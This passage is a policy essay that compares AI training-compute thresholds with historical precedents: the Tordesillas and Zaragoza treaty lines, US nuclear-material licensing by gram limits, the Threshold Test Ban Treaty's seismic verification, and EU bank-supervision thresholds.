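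The lawyers, who had to decide which country possessed the islands, never reached the evidence. Both sides insisted on being the defendant, so that the other would have to prove its case. Portugal's lawyers said their king had held the Moluccas for more than ten years. Charles had already argued that "finding" land meant taking possession of it, which he said only his ships had done. The Portuguese lawyers observed that no one could compel either king to sue, since neither recognised a superior.

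The astronomers and pilots did a little better. They lost the first days to a Portuguese objection to one of Spain's delegates, who had been born in Portugal, and more time to deciding the order of the questions. On 28 May both sides produced globes. The Portuguese globe placed the Moluccas 137 degrees east of Sal, and the Spanish globe placed them 183 degrees east. The true figure is about 150.

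Each side suspected the other of fraud. The Spaniards accused Portugal of shortening the distances on its charts year by year. They also said that a Portuguese globe already had a line 21½ degrees west of Santo Antão, roughly where Spain wanted it. The Portuguese delegates told the notaries to record only that they had seen a reddish band. The story about the globe comes from the Spanish side's statement, and the surviving extract from the conference records is hardly neutral, with Portuguese arguments dismissed as "trifling".

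On 30 May the Portuguese delegates proposed to measure the longitudes by astronomical methods, such as timing lunar eclipses or observing the moon's distance from a fixed star, and asked for another month. The Spaniards replied that even a month would be too short and that Portugal was stalling. Both sides were probably right, since navigators did eventually use the moon's distance from the stars to find longitude at sea, but had no reliable tables for it until the 1760s. The conference broke up on 31 May, after the Spanish delegates voted for Spain and the Portuguese refused to accept the result.

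Hernando Colón, Columbus's son and one of Spain's delegates, had predicted the failure in April. He listed what spoils an estimate of distance at sea, from currents and headwinds to a dirty hull and wet sails, and concluded that neither side could convince the other until a joint expedition measured the length of a degree. He also warned his colleagues that the treaty had never divided the world into equal parts, although many people believed it had. Even so, he thought Spain had a right to Persia, Arabia and India as well.

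Portugal had the better claim under the interpretation that both sides used. The Habele Institute puts the Atlantic line at about 47° west of Greenwich, so the line would continue at about 133° east on the far side of the globe. The Moluccas are at about 127° east, about six degrees inside the Portuguese half. Spain's delegates believed the islands were 30 degrees inside the Spanish half, mainly because they badly underestimated the width of the Pacific.

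The gaps in the treaty mattered less than the lack of a way to measure longitude. If the Cape Verde Islands are placed where modern maps show them, all four readings in the table give the Moluccas to Portugal, although the last does so by only about a degree. The choice of island and league could shift the line by 9 degrees, while the two globes differed by 46 degrees.

### The purchase at Zaragoza

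On 22 April 1529, at Zaragoza, Charles settled the matter by selling all his rights to the Moluccas to King John III of Portugal for 350,000 gold ducats. He needed funds for his wars in Europe and had married Isabella of Portugal in 1526, as Princeton University Library explains. The islands were also hard for Spain to use. Guampedia's *Treaty of Zaragoza* notes that Spanish ships could reach them fairly easily by sailing west but that returning to Mexico was almost impossible. Portugal had bought islands that were already on its side of the line, but neither king could have known that.

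Charles could cancel the sale at any time by returning the whole sum, though Spain never did. The treaty also let Portugal ask for a new panel of astronomers and pilots to decide who had really owned the islands. If the panel ruled for Portugal, Spain would have to refund the money within four years. These clauses made the treaty easier to sign, because neither king had to admit that he was wrong.

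The treaty added a second line, 297½ leagues east of the Moluccas, and barred Spanish ships from the seas west of it. This time the negotiators set a degree at 17½ leagues and didn't wait for anyone to measure the position on the spot. They ordered two identical copies of a chart from Seville, which both kings would sign and seal. The treaty treated the Moluccas as being where the chart showed them, "although in truth" they might be farther east or west.

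A Spanish captain who crossed the new line in a storm or by mistake would escape punishment if he left as soon as he could. If spices of doubtful origin turned up in a port, officials would hold them in the name of both kings while each side sent an equal number of ships to find out where the spices came from.

A regulator and a developer who disagree about how to count training compute could use one formula as Spain and Portugal used the Zaragoza chart, agreeing on it in advance and treating its result as the legal total. That would prevent many disputes over models near the threshold. The comparison fails because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Territory does not move, so the 1529 chart was as useful in 1600 as when the kings signed it.

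### Settlers and kings who ignored the lines

Spain was the first to break the Zaragoza treaty on a large scale. The Philippines lie about 20 degrees west of the line, in the area Spain had promised not to enter. Charles decided to colonise them anyway in 1542, judging that Portugal wouldn't object because the islands had no spices. A Spanish expedition founded a settlement at Cebu in 1565, and Manila followed in 1571. Under the treaty, Spain would lose its right to buy back the Moluccas, which it wasn't using, and owe a fine of 200,000 ducats, which no court could enforce.

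Portugal did the same in South America. The historian Álvarez Iglesias describes how the Portuguese ignored the Tordesillas meridian and expanded across it for more than two centuries. Nobody built the boundary towers that the treaty called for, which would have stood in country that few Europeans had seen. Between 1580 and 1640 one king ruled both countries, so he had less reason to care which of his subjects had crossed the line. By the time the crowns separated, Portuguese settlers, missionaries and slave raiders were well established beyond it.

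Other rulers had never accepted the division. Francis I of France said he would like to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. Henry VII of England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497, three years after the treaty. The Pope could threaten trespassers with excommunication, but this meant little to England and the Netherlands once they had become Protestant. Portugal's purchase did not stop the Dutch from conquering the Moluccas in the early 1600s.

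World History Encyclopedia notes that the treaty ignored the people who already lived in the divided lands and their own borders. They had not agreed to either line, and most could not have known that one existed.

### Possession in place of the line

Spain and Portugal cancelled the Tordesillas line in the Treaty of Madrid, signed on 13 January 1750, and based their border in South America mainly on the land each actually held. The negotiators described the border by rivers and other natural features, which surveyors from both sides could find without agreeing on a longitude. Portugal kept the Amazon basin and Spain kept the Philippines, which were their largest breaches of the old line.

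Possession was much easier to establish than distance from the Cape Verde Islands, but it favoured whichever crown had taken more land across the old line. It also didn't settle every dispute. Portugal agreed to give up Sacramento, a trading post on the River Plate, in return for land with seven Jesuit missions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)*, the attempt to clear the missions met bloody resistance in 1754 and 1756, and the two crowns annulled the treaty in 1761. When they redrew the border in 1777, they again followed rivers and existing settlements, with some changes in Spain's favour, and did not use the 370-league measure.

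## Nuclear material in the United States: a quantity that separates state from federal licensing

American law divides the licensing of some nuclear materials between the states and the federal government by weight. A laboratory with good scales can check this limit, whereas Spain and Portugal couldn't locate their dividing line. The federal regulator last amended the limit in 1965. The two levels of government still went to court, mostly over questions unrelated to weight.

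### How a state takes over from the federal regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing reactors and most radioactive materials. In 1959 Congress added section 274, which lets states take over part of this work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced the AEC as the federal licensing agency in 1975.

Under section 274, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a state's governor can sign an agreement with the NRC, which then gives up its authority within that state over one or more of these materials:

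- byproduct material, which includes the radioactive isotopes that hospitals and factories use;
- source material, which is mainly uranium and thorium that nobody has enriched;
- special nuclear material, meaning plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but only "in quantities not sufficient to form a critical mass".

A critical mass is the amount needed to keep a nuclear chain reaction going. The quantity limit applies only to special nuclear material, so a state can license any amount of radioactive cobalt at a hospital. The federal government still licenses reactors, enrichment plants, imports and exports in every state.

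The governor must certify that the state can protect the public from radiation. The NRC must publish the proposed agreement for comment and then find the state's programme adequate and compatible with its own. TMIA's *States and Startups Are Suing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* counted 39 states with such agreements. In the other states, the NRC licenses all three kinds of material.

### The gram limits

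The critical mass of a nuclear material depends on the material's shape and on what surrounds it. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 has to weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. Less than one kilogram can be enough if the uranium is dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split other atoms.

No official could run a licensing system on a standard that varied so much, so in February 1962 the AEC issued a rule that replaced it with fixed weights. The current text, in eCFR's *Critical mass*, treats special nuclear material as too little to form a critical mass if there are no more than:

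- 350 grams of uranium-235,
- 200 grams of uranium-233, or
- 200 grams of plutonium.

Each limit is less than half the smallest amount that could go critical in water. For enriched uranium, only the uranium-235 counts, so ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 3% count as 300 grams.

For a mixture, the licensee divides the weight of each material by that material's limit and adds the results. If the sum is 1 or less, the state has authority. The first mixture below is the example in the rule, and the second adds two grams of plutonium to it.

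| Uranium-235 | Uranium-233 | Plutonium | Sum of fractions | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 g (0.50) | 50 g (0.25) | 50 g (0.25) | 1.00 | State |
| 175 g (0.50) | 50 g (0.25) | 52 g (0.26) | 1.01 | NRC |

The second mixture weighs 277 grams. A state could license a heavier amount, 340 grams, if it were all uranium-235, because uranium-235 counts for less per gram toward the limit.

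The total is the amount a licensee is authorised to have at a site at any one time, which may be more than it has. A company that wants permission to hold up to 360 grams of uranium-235 has to apply to the NRC, even if it expects to keep only 50 grams. This settles which regulator is in charge before any material arrives. The licensee then weighs its stock to show that it is staying within its licence, and inspectors can weigh it again.

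### Material in two places or with two owners

The licensee adds up the material it may hold at each plant or other authorised location separately. A company with 300 grams of uranium-235 in each of two cities is therefore licensed by the state for both. If it moved everything to one laboratory, it would have 600 grams there and need a federal licence.

Material in one city can't form a critical mass with material in another, so counting each location separately makes physical sense, even though it looks like a loophole. Two buildings on one campus would be harder to classify, because the rule sets no minimum distance between locations. The NRC would have to interpret its own rule, and a federal court could review its interpretation.

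The rule also counts each licensee separately, so two companies could each hold 300 grams of uranium-235 in the same building and both stay under the limit. In its own licensing, the AEC dealt with neighbours through another rule, preserved in an NRC archive, which also counted material that the applicant's federal licence didn't cover. The AEC added the plutonium and uranium-233 to 0.6 times the uranium-235. If the total exceeded 300 grams, as the two companies' combined 360 grams would, the applicant had to show that it would keep its material safely apart from the rest, or submit a detailed safety evaluation. The AEC could thus deal with the danger from a neighbour's material without changing who licensed it.

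### What the NRC keeps below the limit

The state's authority covers only protection from radiation. The NRC keeps its powers over national security and theft, and eCFR's *Commission regulatory authority for physical protection* applies them to some material in quantities above 15 grams. The state may therefore regulate workers' exposure at a laboratory with 100 grams of plutonium powder, while the NRC regulates the laboratory's physical security. The state can't license federal agencies, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical mass* (2012) excludes them from the exemption from federal rules that other licensees receive.

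The NRC also reviews each state's programme periodically. It can suspend or end an agreement, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if public safety requires it or the state hasn't met the conditions. In an emergency, if the state hasn't acted within a reasonable time, the NRC can step in without a hearing, but only while the danger lasts and only as far as necessary to contain it. A governor can also ask the NRC to take the work back, and Idaho gave up its agreement in 1991.

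These powers make the exact position of the line less important. If a state supervises 300 grams of uranium poorly, the NRC can fix the problem without lowering the limit. Nobody has had to update the limit for better technology, because it comes from physics, and the amount of plutonium needed for a chain reaction is the same today as it was in 1965.

The NRC can change the gram limits by amending its own rule, but only Congress could replace critical mass as the test. States that have copied the limits would also have to amend their own regulations. Minnesota Administrative Rules' *Critical Mass*, for example, repeats the three weights and the formula for mixtures. The NRC's power to set the boundary of its own authority is less suspect than it would normally be, because section 274 makes the NRC give up authority it already had, and a state that dislikes the terms doesn't have to sign.

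### Three disputes that weight could not settle

Minnesota had earlier resisted the federal division of authority. In 1969 its pollution agency gave Northern States Power a permit for a reactor at Monticello, with limits on radioactive waste much stricter than the AEC's. The company sued. In 1971 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* that only the federal government could regulate radiation from a reactor, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year without an opinion.

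The Eighth Circuit relied partly on section 274, which let states take over regulation of smaller hazards by agreement but expressly excluded reactors from those agreements. The court reasoned that Congress could hardly have meant to let states regulate reactors without an agreement. Minnesota wanted to be stricter than the AEC, but the court held that this made no difference. Congress reversed part of this result in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to let states set tighter limits on radioactive air pollution.

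California tried a different approach with a 1976 law that barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility, argued that the law regulated safety, which was a federal responsibility. California replied that its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to close early, at great cost to its customers.

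The Supreme Court unanimously sided with California in 1983. Section 274 leaves states free to regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", and states had always decided whether a power station was needed and what it should cost. The justices declined to search for a hidden safety motive, which was sensible because members of a legislature have different motives. But this makes the division of authority depend on the reason a state gives. California could block a reactor because of the cost of its waste, but not because of the danger.

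The third case, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), was about compensation. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was found to be contaminated with plutonium in November 1974, shortly before she died in a car crash. Her family sued under state law, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Kerr-McGee argued that such an award amounted to state safety regulation.

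Five of the nine justices let the family seek punitive damages. They admitted that letting a state jury punish a company for unsafe conduct was in tension with exclusive federal safety rules, but concluded that Congress had accepted this tension because it assumed injured people could still sue under state law. The dissenters had a good point that a company will respond to a $10 million verdict much as it would to a fine. The case ended in 1986 with a settlement of about $1.4 million.

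The Eighth Circuit has since gone further, holding that state tort law, rather than federal dose limits, sets the standard of care for radiation injuries, Holland & Knight (2025) reports. Juries could therefore find a company negligent even if it had complied with the federal limits, although the same court had earlier stopped Minnesota from setting stricter ones.

### A quantity without a number

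Congress also used a quantity to decide which reactors need a federal licence, but did not specify the number. The 1954 Act requires a licence for equipment that can use special nuclear material in a quantity "of significance to the common defense and security", or in a way that affects public health and safety. In 1956 the AEC adopted a rule under which practically every reactor met this test.

Texas, Utah and the start-up Last Energy challenged that rule in December 2024, and other states and companies joined them. The State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025) points out that a 1946 law had covered any device capable of using fissionable material. Congress narrowed the definition in 1954, and the AEC said at the time that certain small reactors wouldn't need licences. Two years later it included them without giving a reason. The rule covers even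 a five-watt reactor at Texas A&M University.

According to *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* (Camacho, 2025), the NRC's defense was mainly procedural. The agency argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court and decades too late. It also cited a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC to write requirements for microreactors, which suggests that Congress thought the agency had authority over them.

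The plaintiffs seem to have the better reading of the 1954 text, since the words about quantity have no effect if every reactor qualifies. But they didn't propose a number to replace the 1956 rule. Their lawyer, Michael Buschbacher, said the NRC should work out the exact line and would still decide which designs were safe enough not to need its license. The agency would then again be choosing the limits of its own jurisdiction. Many established reactor companies opposed the suit because they feared different rules in every state.

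Even if the plaintiffs had won completely, the NRC would have kept some of its authority. A working reactor contains a critical mass by definition, so its fuel exceeds the gram limits. A state might therefore have licensed the reactor while the NRC licensed the uranium inside it. The plaintiffs accept in their complaint that federal oversight of the fuel would continue.

No court had ruled by the autumn of 2026. In October, nuclear-news' *Details emerge on Valar's Utah plans* (2026) reported that the states had filed to drop out of the lawsuit and that the three remaining companies were considering their next steps. One of them, Valar Atomics, had already run a test reactor in Utah under a Department of Energy authorisation, a separate federal route. Last Energy had tried another route, petitioning the NRC with Florida's attorney general to declare that its reactors don't need a licence,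 according to the State AG Report's *FL AG Energized About Reducing Regulatory Burdens On Nuclear Reactors*. But on 20 October the company applied to the NRC for permission to build in Texas, as Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026) reports.

### How far compute resembles plutonium

Training compute has some of the features that make the gram limits work. A developer decides how much compute to use before a training run, just as a laboratory decides how much plutonium to request, so both can know early which regulator they will deal with. A law can also set either threshold below the dangerous amount to leave a margin for error.

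A chain reaction can't sustain itself below a critical mass, but nothing comparable happens to an AI model at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A model's abilities improve unevenly both below and above those thresholds, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The gram limits have worked for sixty years without revision, but a compute threshold would need regular revision to serve the same purpose.

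Compute is also harder to check afterward. Plutonium stays in the laboratory, where an inspector can weigh it again, but once a training run is over, only records remain, and most of them belong to the developer. Splitting a training run across three sites still produces the same model, with the same dangers, so a law that counted each site separately, as the nuclear rule does, would be easy to evade.

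The formula for mixtures looks more promising, because it gives a gram of plutonium more weight than a gram of uranium-235. An AI law could likewise count an operation in reinforcement learning more heavily than one in pre-training if it added more capability. But while physicists can measure how much of each material sustains a chain reaction, nobody has comparable figures for different kinds of training, and any such figures would probably change with every new method.

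The legal arrangements would be easier to copy. A federal AI agency could let states license models below a threshold, review their work, and take back a state's authority if the state did the job badly. It could also keep control of security at every size, so that a state supervised a small model's safety tests while the agency supervised the protection of its weights. The politics would be harder than in 1959, when the federal government offered states authority, because states already regulate frontier models and would have to give some of that authority up. Congress would also have to decide whether a state could still refuse a data centre because of its electricity costs, and whether a jury could punish a developer that had followed every federal rule.

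## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests: a disputed measurement and its settlement

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, agreeing not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Neither country could measure the other's yields directly, so each had to estimate them from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away. In the 1980s, these estimates led the US government to accuse the Soviet Union of probable violations, though many seismologists thought there had been none.

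The 150-kiloton limit separated the tests both countries permitted from those both prohibited. It did not divide authority between regulators, as the gram limits do, but it is still a useful precedent for compute because the two countries disagreed about a measured quantity and eventually found a way to settle most of the disagreement.

### A limit that neither side could check

The treaty was meant to restrain the development of very powerful weapons. Both countries had tested bombs many times larger than 150 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb, by comparison, had a yield of about 13 kilotons. A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to individual nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. France and China were also testing weapons, but neither treaty bound them.

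No court or agency could rule on whether a test had exceeded the limit. The US Senate withheld its consent to the treaty for years, at least partly because of doubts that Soviet tests could be measured well enough. But the data that would help measure them would come only after ratification, when the original protocol required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. Even without ratification, both governments said they would respect the limit from 31 March 1976.

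### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the earth, and a larger explosion sends larger waves. Seismologists convert the size of the waves into a magnitude, as they do for earthquakes, and then use a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

They find the constants a and b from explosions whose yields they already know. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why this caused trouble. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests and some French ones, so they had calibrated the formula for the Nevada test site. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a passing wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly, so an explosion there looks much larger from a distance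 than an identical one in Nevada.

The constants that the US government used are classified. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives a formula with a = 4.48 and b = 0.79 for Shagan River, the part of the Kazakhstan site where the largest tests took place. Sykes estimated the difference between the two countries' sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units for explosions in the same type of rock. Subtracting 0.35 from a gives an approximate formula for Nevada, with a = 4.13 and b unchanged.

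Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1.

- With the Shagan River formula, log(yield) = (6.1 − 4.48) ÷ 0.79 = 2.05, so the yield is about 112 kilotons.
- With the Nevada formula, log(yield) = (6.1 − 4.13) ÷ 0.79 = 2.49, so the yield is about 312 kilotons.

The first result is well within the limit, and the second is more than double it. A small difference in magnitude produces a large difference in estimated yield because the scale is logarithmic.

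American analysts knew about the difference and applied a "bias correction" for it, but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In this example, a correction of 0.2 instead of 0.35 would give 174 kilotons, and any correction below about 0.25 would make a legal test look like a violation. Scientific panels advising the government recommended a larger correction several times during the 1970s and 1980s, and the government raised it more than once.

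### The charge of "likely" violations

In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. One seismic argument for this was that several Soviet tests had produced larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The other was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, so if the Soviets had been testing up to the limit at first, they must have exceeded it later.

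The first argument depends on the bias correction. Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 to calculate the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Waves that travel deep through the earth gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Adding surface waves, where measurements existed, reduced the highest figure to 161 and the average to 150. These yields are about what one would expect from a country testing up to the limit and obeying it.

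The second argument assumes that the Soviets tested at the limit from the start. Critics replied that test sizes in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviets might also have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site.

I find a comparison by the Office of Technology Assessment more persuasive than either reply. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above the limit. Anyone who took the Soviet estimates as proof of cheating would therefore have had to conclude that the United States had cheated too.

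The office concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with observing a yield limit, and that this limit was compatible with 150 kilotons. It relied partly on statistical studies by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet Union. The administration may also have had secret non-seismic evidence. But a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel considered seismic data the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields, so any such evidence was presumably weaker.

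### What a reading above 150 kilotons proves

Even with the right bias correction, repeated measurements of the same yield scatter around the true figure. Seismologists describe this scatter with a factor of uncertainty. A factor of 2 means that the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300 kilotons.

Suppose an inspector treats every central estimate above 150 kilotons as a violation. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a country that never breaks the limit still faces these chances of an accusation after each test:

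| True yield | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 0.1% |
| 120 kilotons | 26% | 5% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% |

More accurate instruments protect a country that stays well below the limit, but not one that tests exactly at it, because half of that country's readings will be above the limit however small the errors are. A military programme has good reason to test close to the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a country tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, a measurement system with a factor-of-2 uncertainty would have a 92% chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more.

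The inspector therefore has to set the reading that triggers an accusation above the legal limit. To falsely accuse a country testing at the limit no more than once in 40 tests, the inspector would need a reading above 300 kilotons if the uncertainty is a factor of 2, or above 195 if it is a factor of 1.3. At the same risk of false accusation, the less accurate system would catch a 225-kiloton test about one time in five, and the more accurate one about six times in seven.

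This tolerance doesn't raise the limit to 195 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment compared it to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which police don't enforce at 58.7 because speedometers and radar are slightly inaccurate. A driver who relies on this and goes 64 may still get a ticket if the radar reads high. A country that tests at 190 kilotons takes the same kind of risk, which grows with every test. In 1987 the Pentagon told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening three times in a row was roughly 1 in 64,000.

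That reassurance applies only to random error. An error that always goes in the same direction, such as a wrong bias correction, is more serious. If the correction is too small, a country that obeys the limit will appear to break it in test after test, and averaging more readings won't help. If the correction is too large and the testing country knows this, it can exceed the limit without appearing to. The two countries therefore needed to calibrate each other's test sites before more accurate instruments could help much.

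### The joint experiments

In July 1987 the Soviet Union invited American scientists to measure explosions at its test site and asked to do the same in Nevada. A country that had been cheating would have been unlikely to make this offer, because calibration from such measurements also improves estimates of past tests. By May 1988 seven Soviet scientists were staying at the Nevada site to prepare for the measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Detonated at Nevada Site*.

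Later that year each country exploded a device with an agreed yield of between 100 and 150 kilotons while the other measured it at the test site. The American method, called CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable and shortens the part that still carries a signal. Equipment on the surface records how fast this happens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so scientists who know the properties of the rock can calculate the yield without relying on tremors measured far away.

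The official results of the Soviet test on 14 September 1988 were classified, but *The New York Times* reported that the American team had measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet team 122. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) estimated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone. The approximate Nevada formula, without correction, would have given more than 300.

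The two governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site. This gave the United States several points for calibrating its formula for Kazakhstan, but it had measured only the joint test itself and had to trust Soviet figures for the rest. Independent researchers checked the yields in other ways. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied 96 explosions at Shagan River and calibrated their scale with a single Soviet test from 1965 whose yield had been published. Sykes calibrated his with tests in other parts of the world, corrected for local geology, and his yields agreed with theirs to within about 15%. He also found that the largest underground explosion at Shagan River, at 193 kilotons, took place in 1973, before the treaty existed.

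### The terms of the settlement

On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) describes its main terms:

- Each country had to give the other geological data about its test sites.
- For tests above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to the site.
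- For tests above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the shock wave on the spot and record seismic waves from stations inside the testing country.
- A joint commission could change technical provisions of the protocol.

The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, as the Arms Control Association records.

The Office of Technology Assessment had argued that on-site measurement would be unnecessary once both countries had calibrated the test sites, because seismic estimates would then be equally accurate. The governments kept on-site measurement anyway, partly to prevent evasion. A country might hide a large explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. Inspections made this harder because the country would have to make the test look like 35 kilotons, rather than 150, to keep inspectors from coming and finding the cavity. The committee thought hiding a 300-kiloton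 test this way would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

An older understanding, which the two governments had recorded by 1976, covered honest mistakes by the testing country. Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so a device meant to release 145 kilotons might release 155. The governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, but either could ask for consultations about them. This allowance covers tests that actually exceeded the limit, unlike the tolerance for measurement error, which covers tests that only appeared to exceed it.

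Using the lower yield estimates that followed calibration, the Senate committee ruled out any major Soviet violation but said that a few slight ones remained possible, though it saw no clear military reason for them. No measurement could have ruled out slight violations, because a test at 155 kilotons looks almost the same as one at 150, and the understanding on slight breaches made it unnecessary to rule them out.

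### Calibrating an estimate of compute

A regulator could calibrate its outside estimates of training compute in much the same way. A developer would train a small model in a data centre while inspectors calculated the number of operations from the model's size and data. A second team would estimate the total from electricity use and chip-hours alone. If the second team's figure was 40% too high, the regulator could correct later estimates for that data centre, and earlier ones if the chips and software had been the same. The developer could also hand over complete logs for several past models, just as the two governments shared data on five past tests.

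The rule about accusations also applies to compute thresholds. If an outside estimate with a factor of 2 uncertainty puts a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be between 6 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25. That estimate justifies asking for the logs, but it is weak grounds for alleging a breach of a limit at 10^25. In the European Union, a mistake would do fairly little harm, since crossing the threshold is legal and the offence is failing to report it. Under a treaty that banned large training runs, a false accusation could lead to sanctions or worse, so calibration would matter far more. Such a treaty could also copy the trigger levels used for nuclear tests and start inspections at about a quarter of the limit.

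The comparison has limits. Seismometers abroad will record a nuclear test even if the testing country doesn't cooperate, but a training run produces no comparable signal, so an inspector has to rely on the developer's records. Calibration also lasts much longer for a test site, because the rock under Kazakhstan barely changes. Developers replace their chips and rewrite their training software every few years, and each change can make an old correction wrong.

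The United States could check its method of estimating yields against its own explosions, and when analysts did so, they found that it made American tests appear to exceed the limit too. A regulator doesn't train frontier models, so it would have to find developers willing to share accurate compute counts to learn how often its method wrongly puts a training run over the threshold.

Random error also affects a developer differently from a Soviet test director. The director couldn't know in advance whether American instruments would read high or low, and so had a reason to stay within the limit. A developer that reports its own compute can pick whichever method gives a total below the threshold, unless the law fixes the method in advance, as the Zaragoza treaty fixed the chart.

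## European banks and mergers: how courts treat cases near a threshold

In the European Union, whether European or national authorities supervise a bank depends mainly on its assets, and which of them review a merger depends on the companies' turnover (annual sales). Both figures come from audited accounts, so officials rarely disagree about them as widely as American analysts did about Soviet test yields. The best-known lawsuits have been about exceptions. A German bank well above its threshold argued that it was too safe to need a European supervisor, and an American company fought a European review of a purchase that fell below every threshold.

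### The €30 billion test

The European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the countries that use the euro, has also supervised banks since November 2014. It supervises "significant" banks directly, while national authorities look after "less significant" ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019) quotes the criteria. A bank normally counts as significant if any one of these is true:

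- its assets exceed €30 billion;
- its assets exceed 20% of its country's annual economic output, unless they are below €5 billion;
- its national supervisor considers it important to the domestic economy, and the ECB agrees after its own assessment;
- it has requested or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

The ECB can also classify a bank as significant if it has subsidiaries in several participating countries and a large share of its business crosses borders.

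The additional criteria make up for the main weakness of a single asset threshold, which ignores the size of a bank's home economy. The failure of a bank with €8 billion in assets would hardly affect Germany, but it could ruin a country with an annual output of €30 billion. The second criterion puts the bank under the ECB in the small country and leaves it with the national supervisor in Germany. Few banks meet any of the criteria, but the 125 banks that the ECB supervised in 2017 held 82% of the sector's assets, according to the news report *EU court rejects rare challenge to ECB authority by German bank*.

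A bank with assets of about €30 billion could change supervisors every year as its loans grew and shrank. The ECB's framework regulation of 2014 prevents this by making it harder to leave direct supervision than to enter it. One year above the threshold is enough to make a bank significant. To return to national supervision, the bank must meet none of the criteria for significance for three calendar years in a row. The bank in this table is invented and meets no criterion except size.

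| Year | Assets at year end | Years in a row below the line | Supervisor after the annual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €29 billion | – | National authority |
| 2 | €31 billion | 0 | ECB |
| 3 | €29 billion | 1 | ECB |
| 4 | €28 billion | 2 | ECB |
| 5 | €29 billion | 3 | National authority |

If the bank had ended the fifth year with €30.5 billion, the count would have started again. The wait also makes it harder for a bank to choose its supervisor by selling loans in December and buying them back in January, because it would have to do so three years in a row. The ECB can shorten the wait in exceptional circumstances, such as the sale of a large part of the bank.

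A model's training compute never falls, so a delay of this kind would make no difference to a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It would be useful for the $500 million revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois, which depends only on revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with revenues of $520 million, $480 million and $510 million in successive years would gain, lose and regain its duty to maintain a safety framework, though the risks from its models might not have changed.

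### A safe bank above the line

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, or L-Bank, is the wholly owned development bank of a German state. It had assets of about €75 billion, two and a half times the threshold. In September 2014 the ECB classified it as significant, and L-Bank asked for an exception.

The law allows an exception for "particular circumstances". The ECB's framework regulation defines these as specific facts that make a bank's classification inappropriate, and requires the term to be interpreted strictly. *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, from the German think tank cep, describes the question as whether L-Bank's status as a state-owned development bank could qualify.

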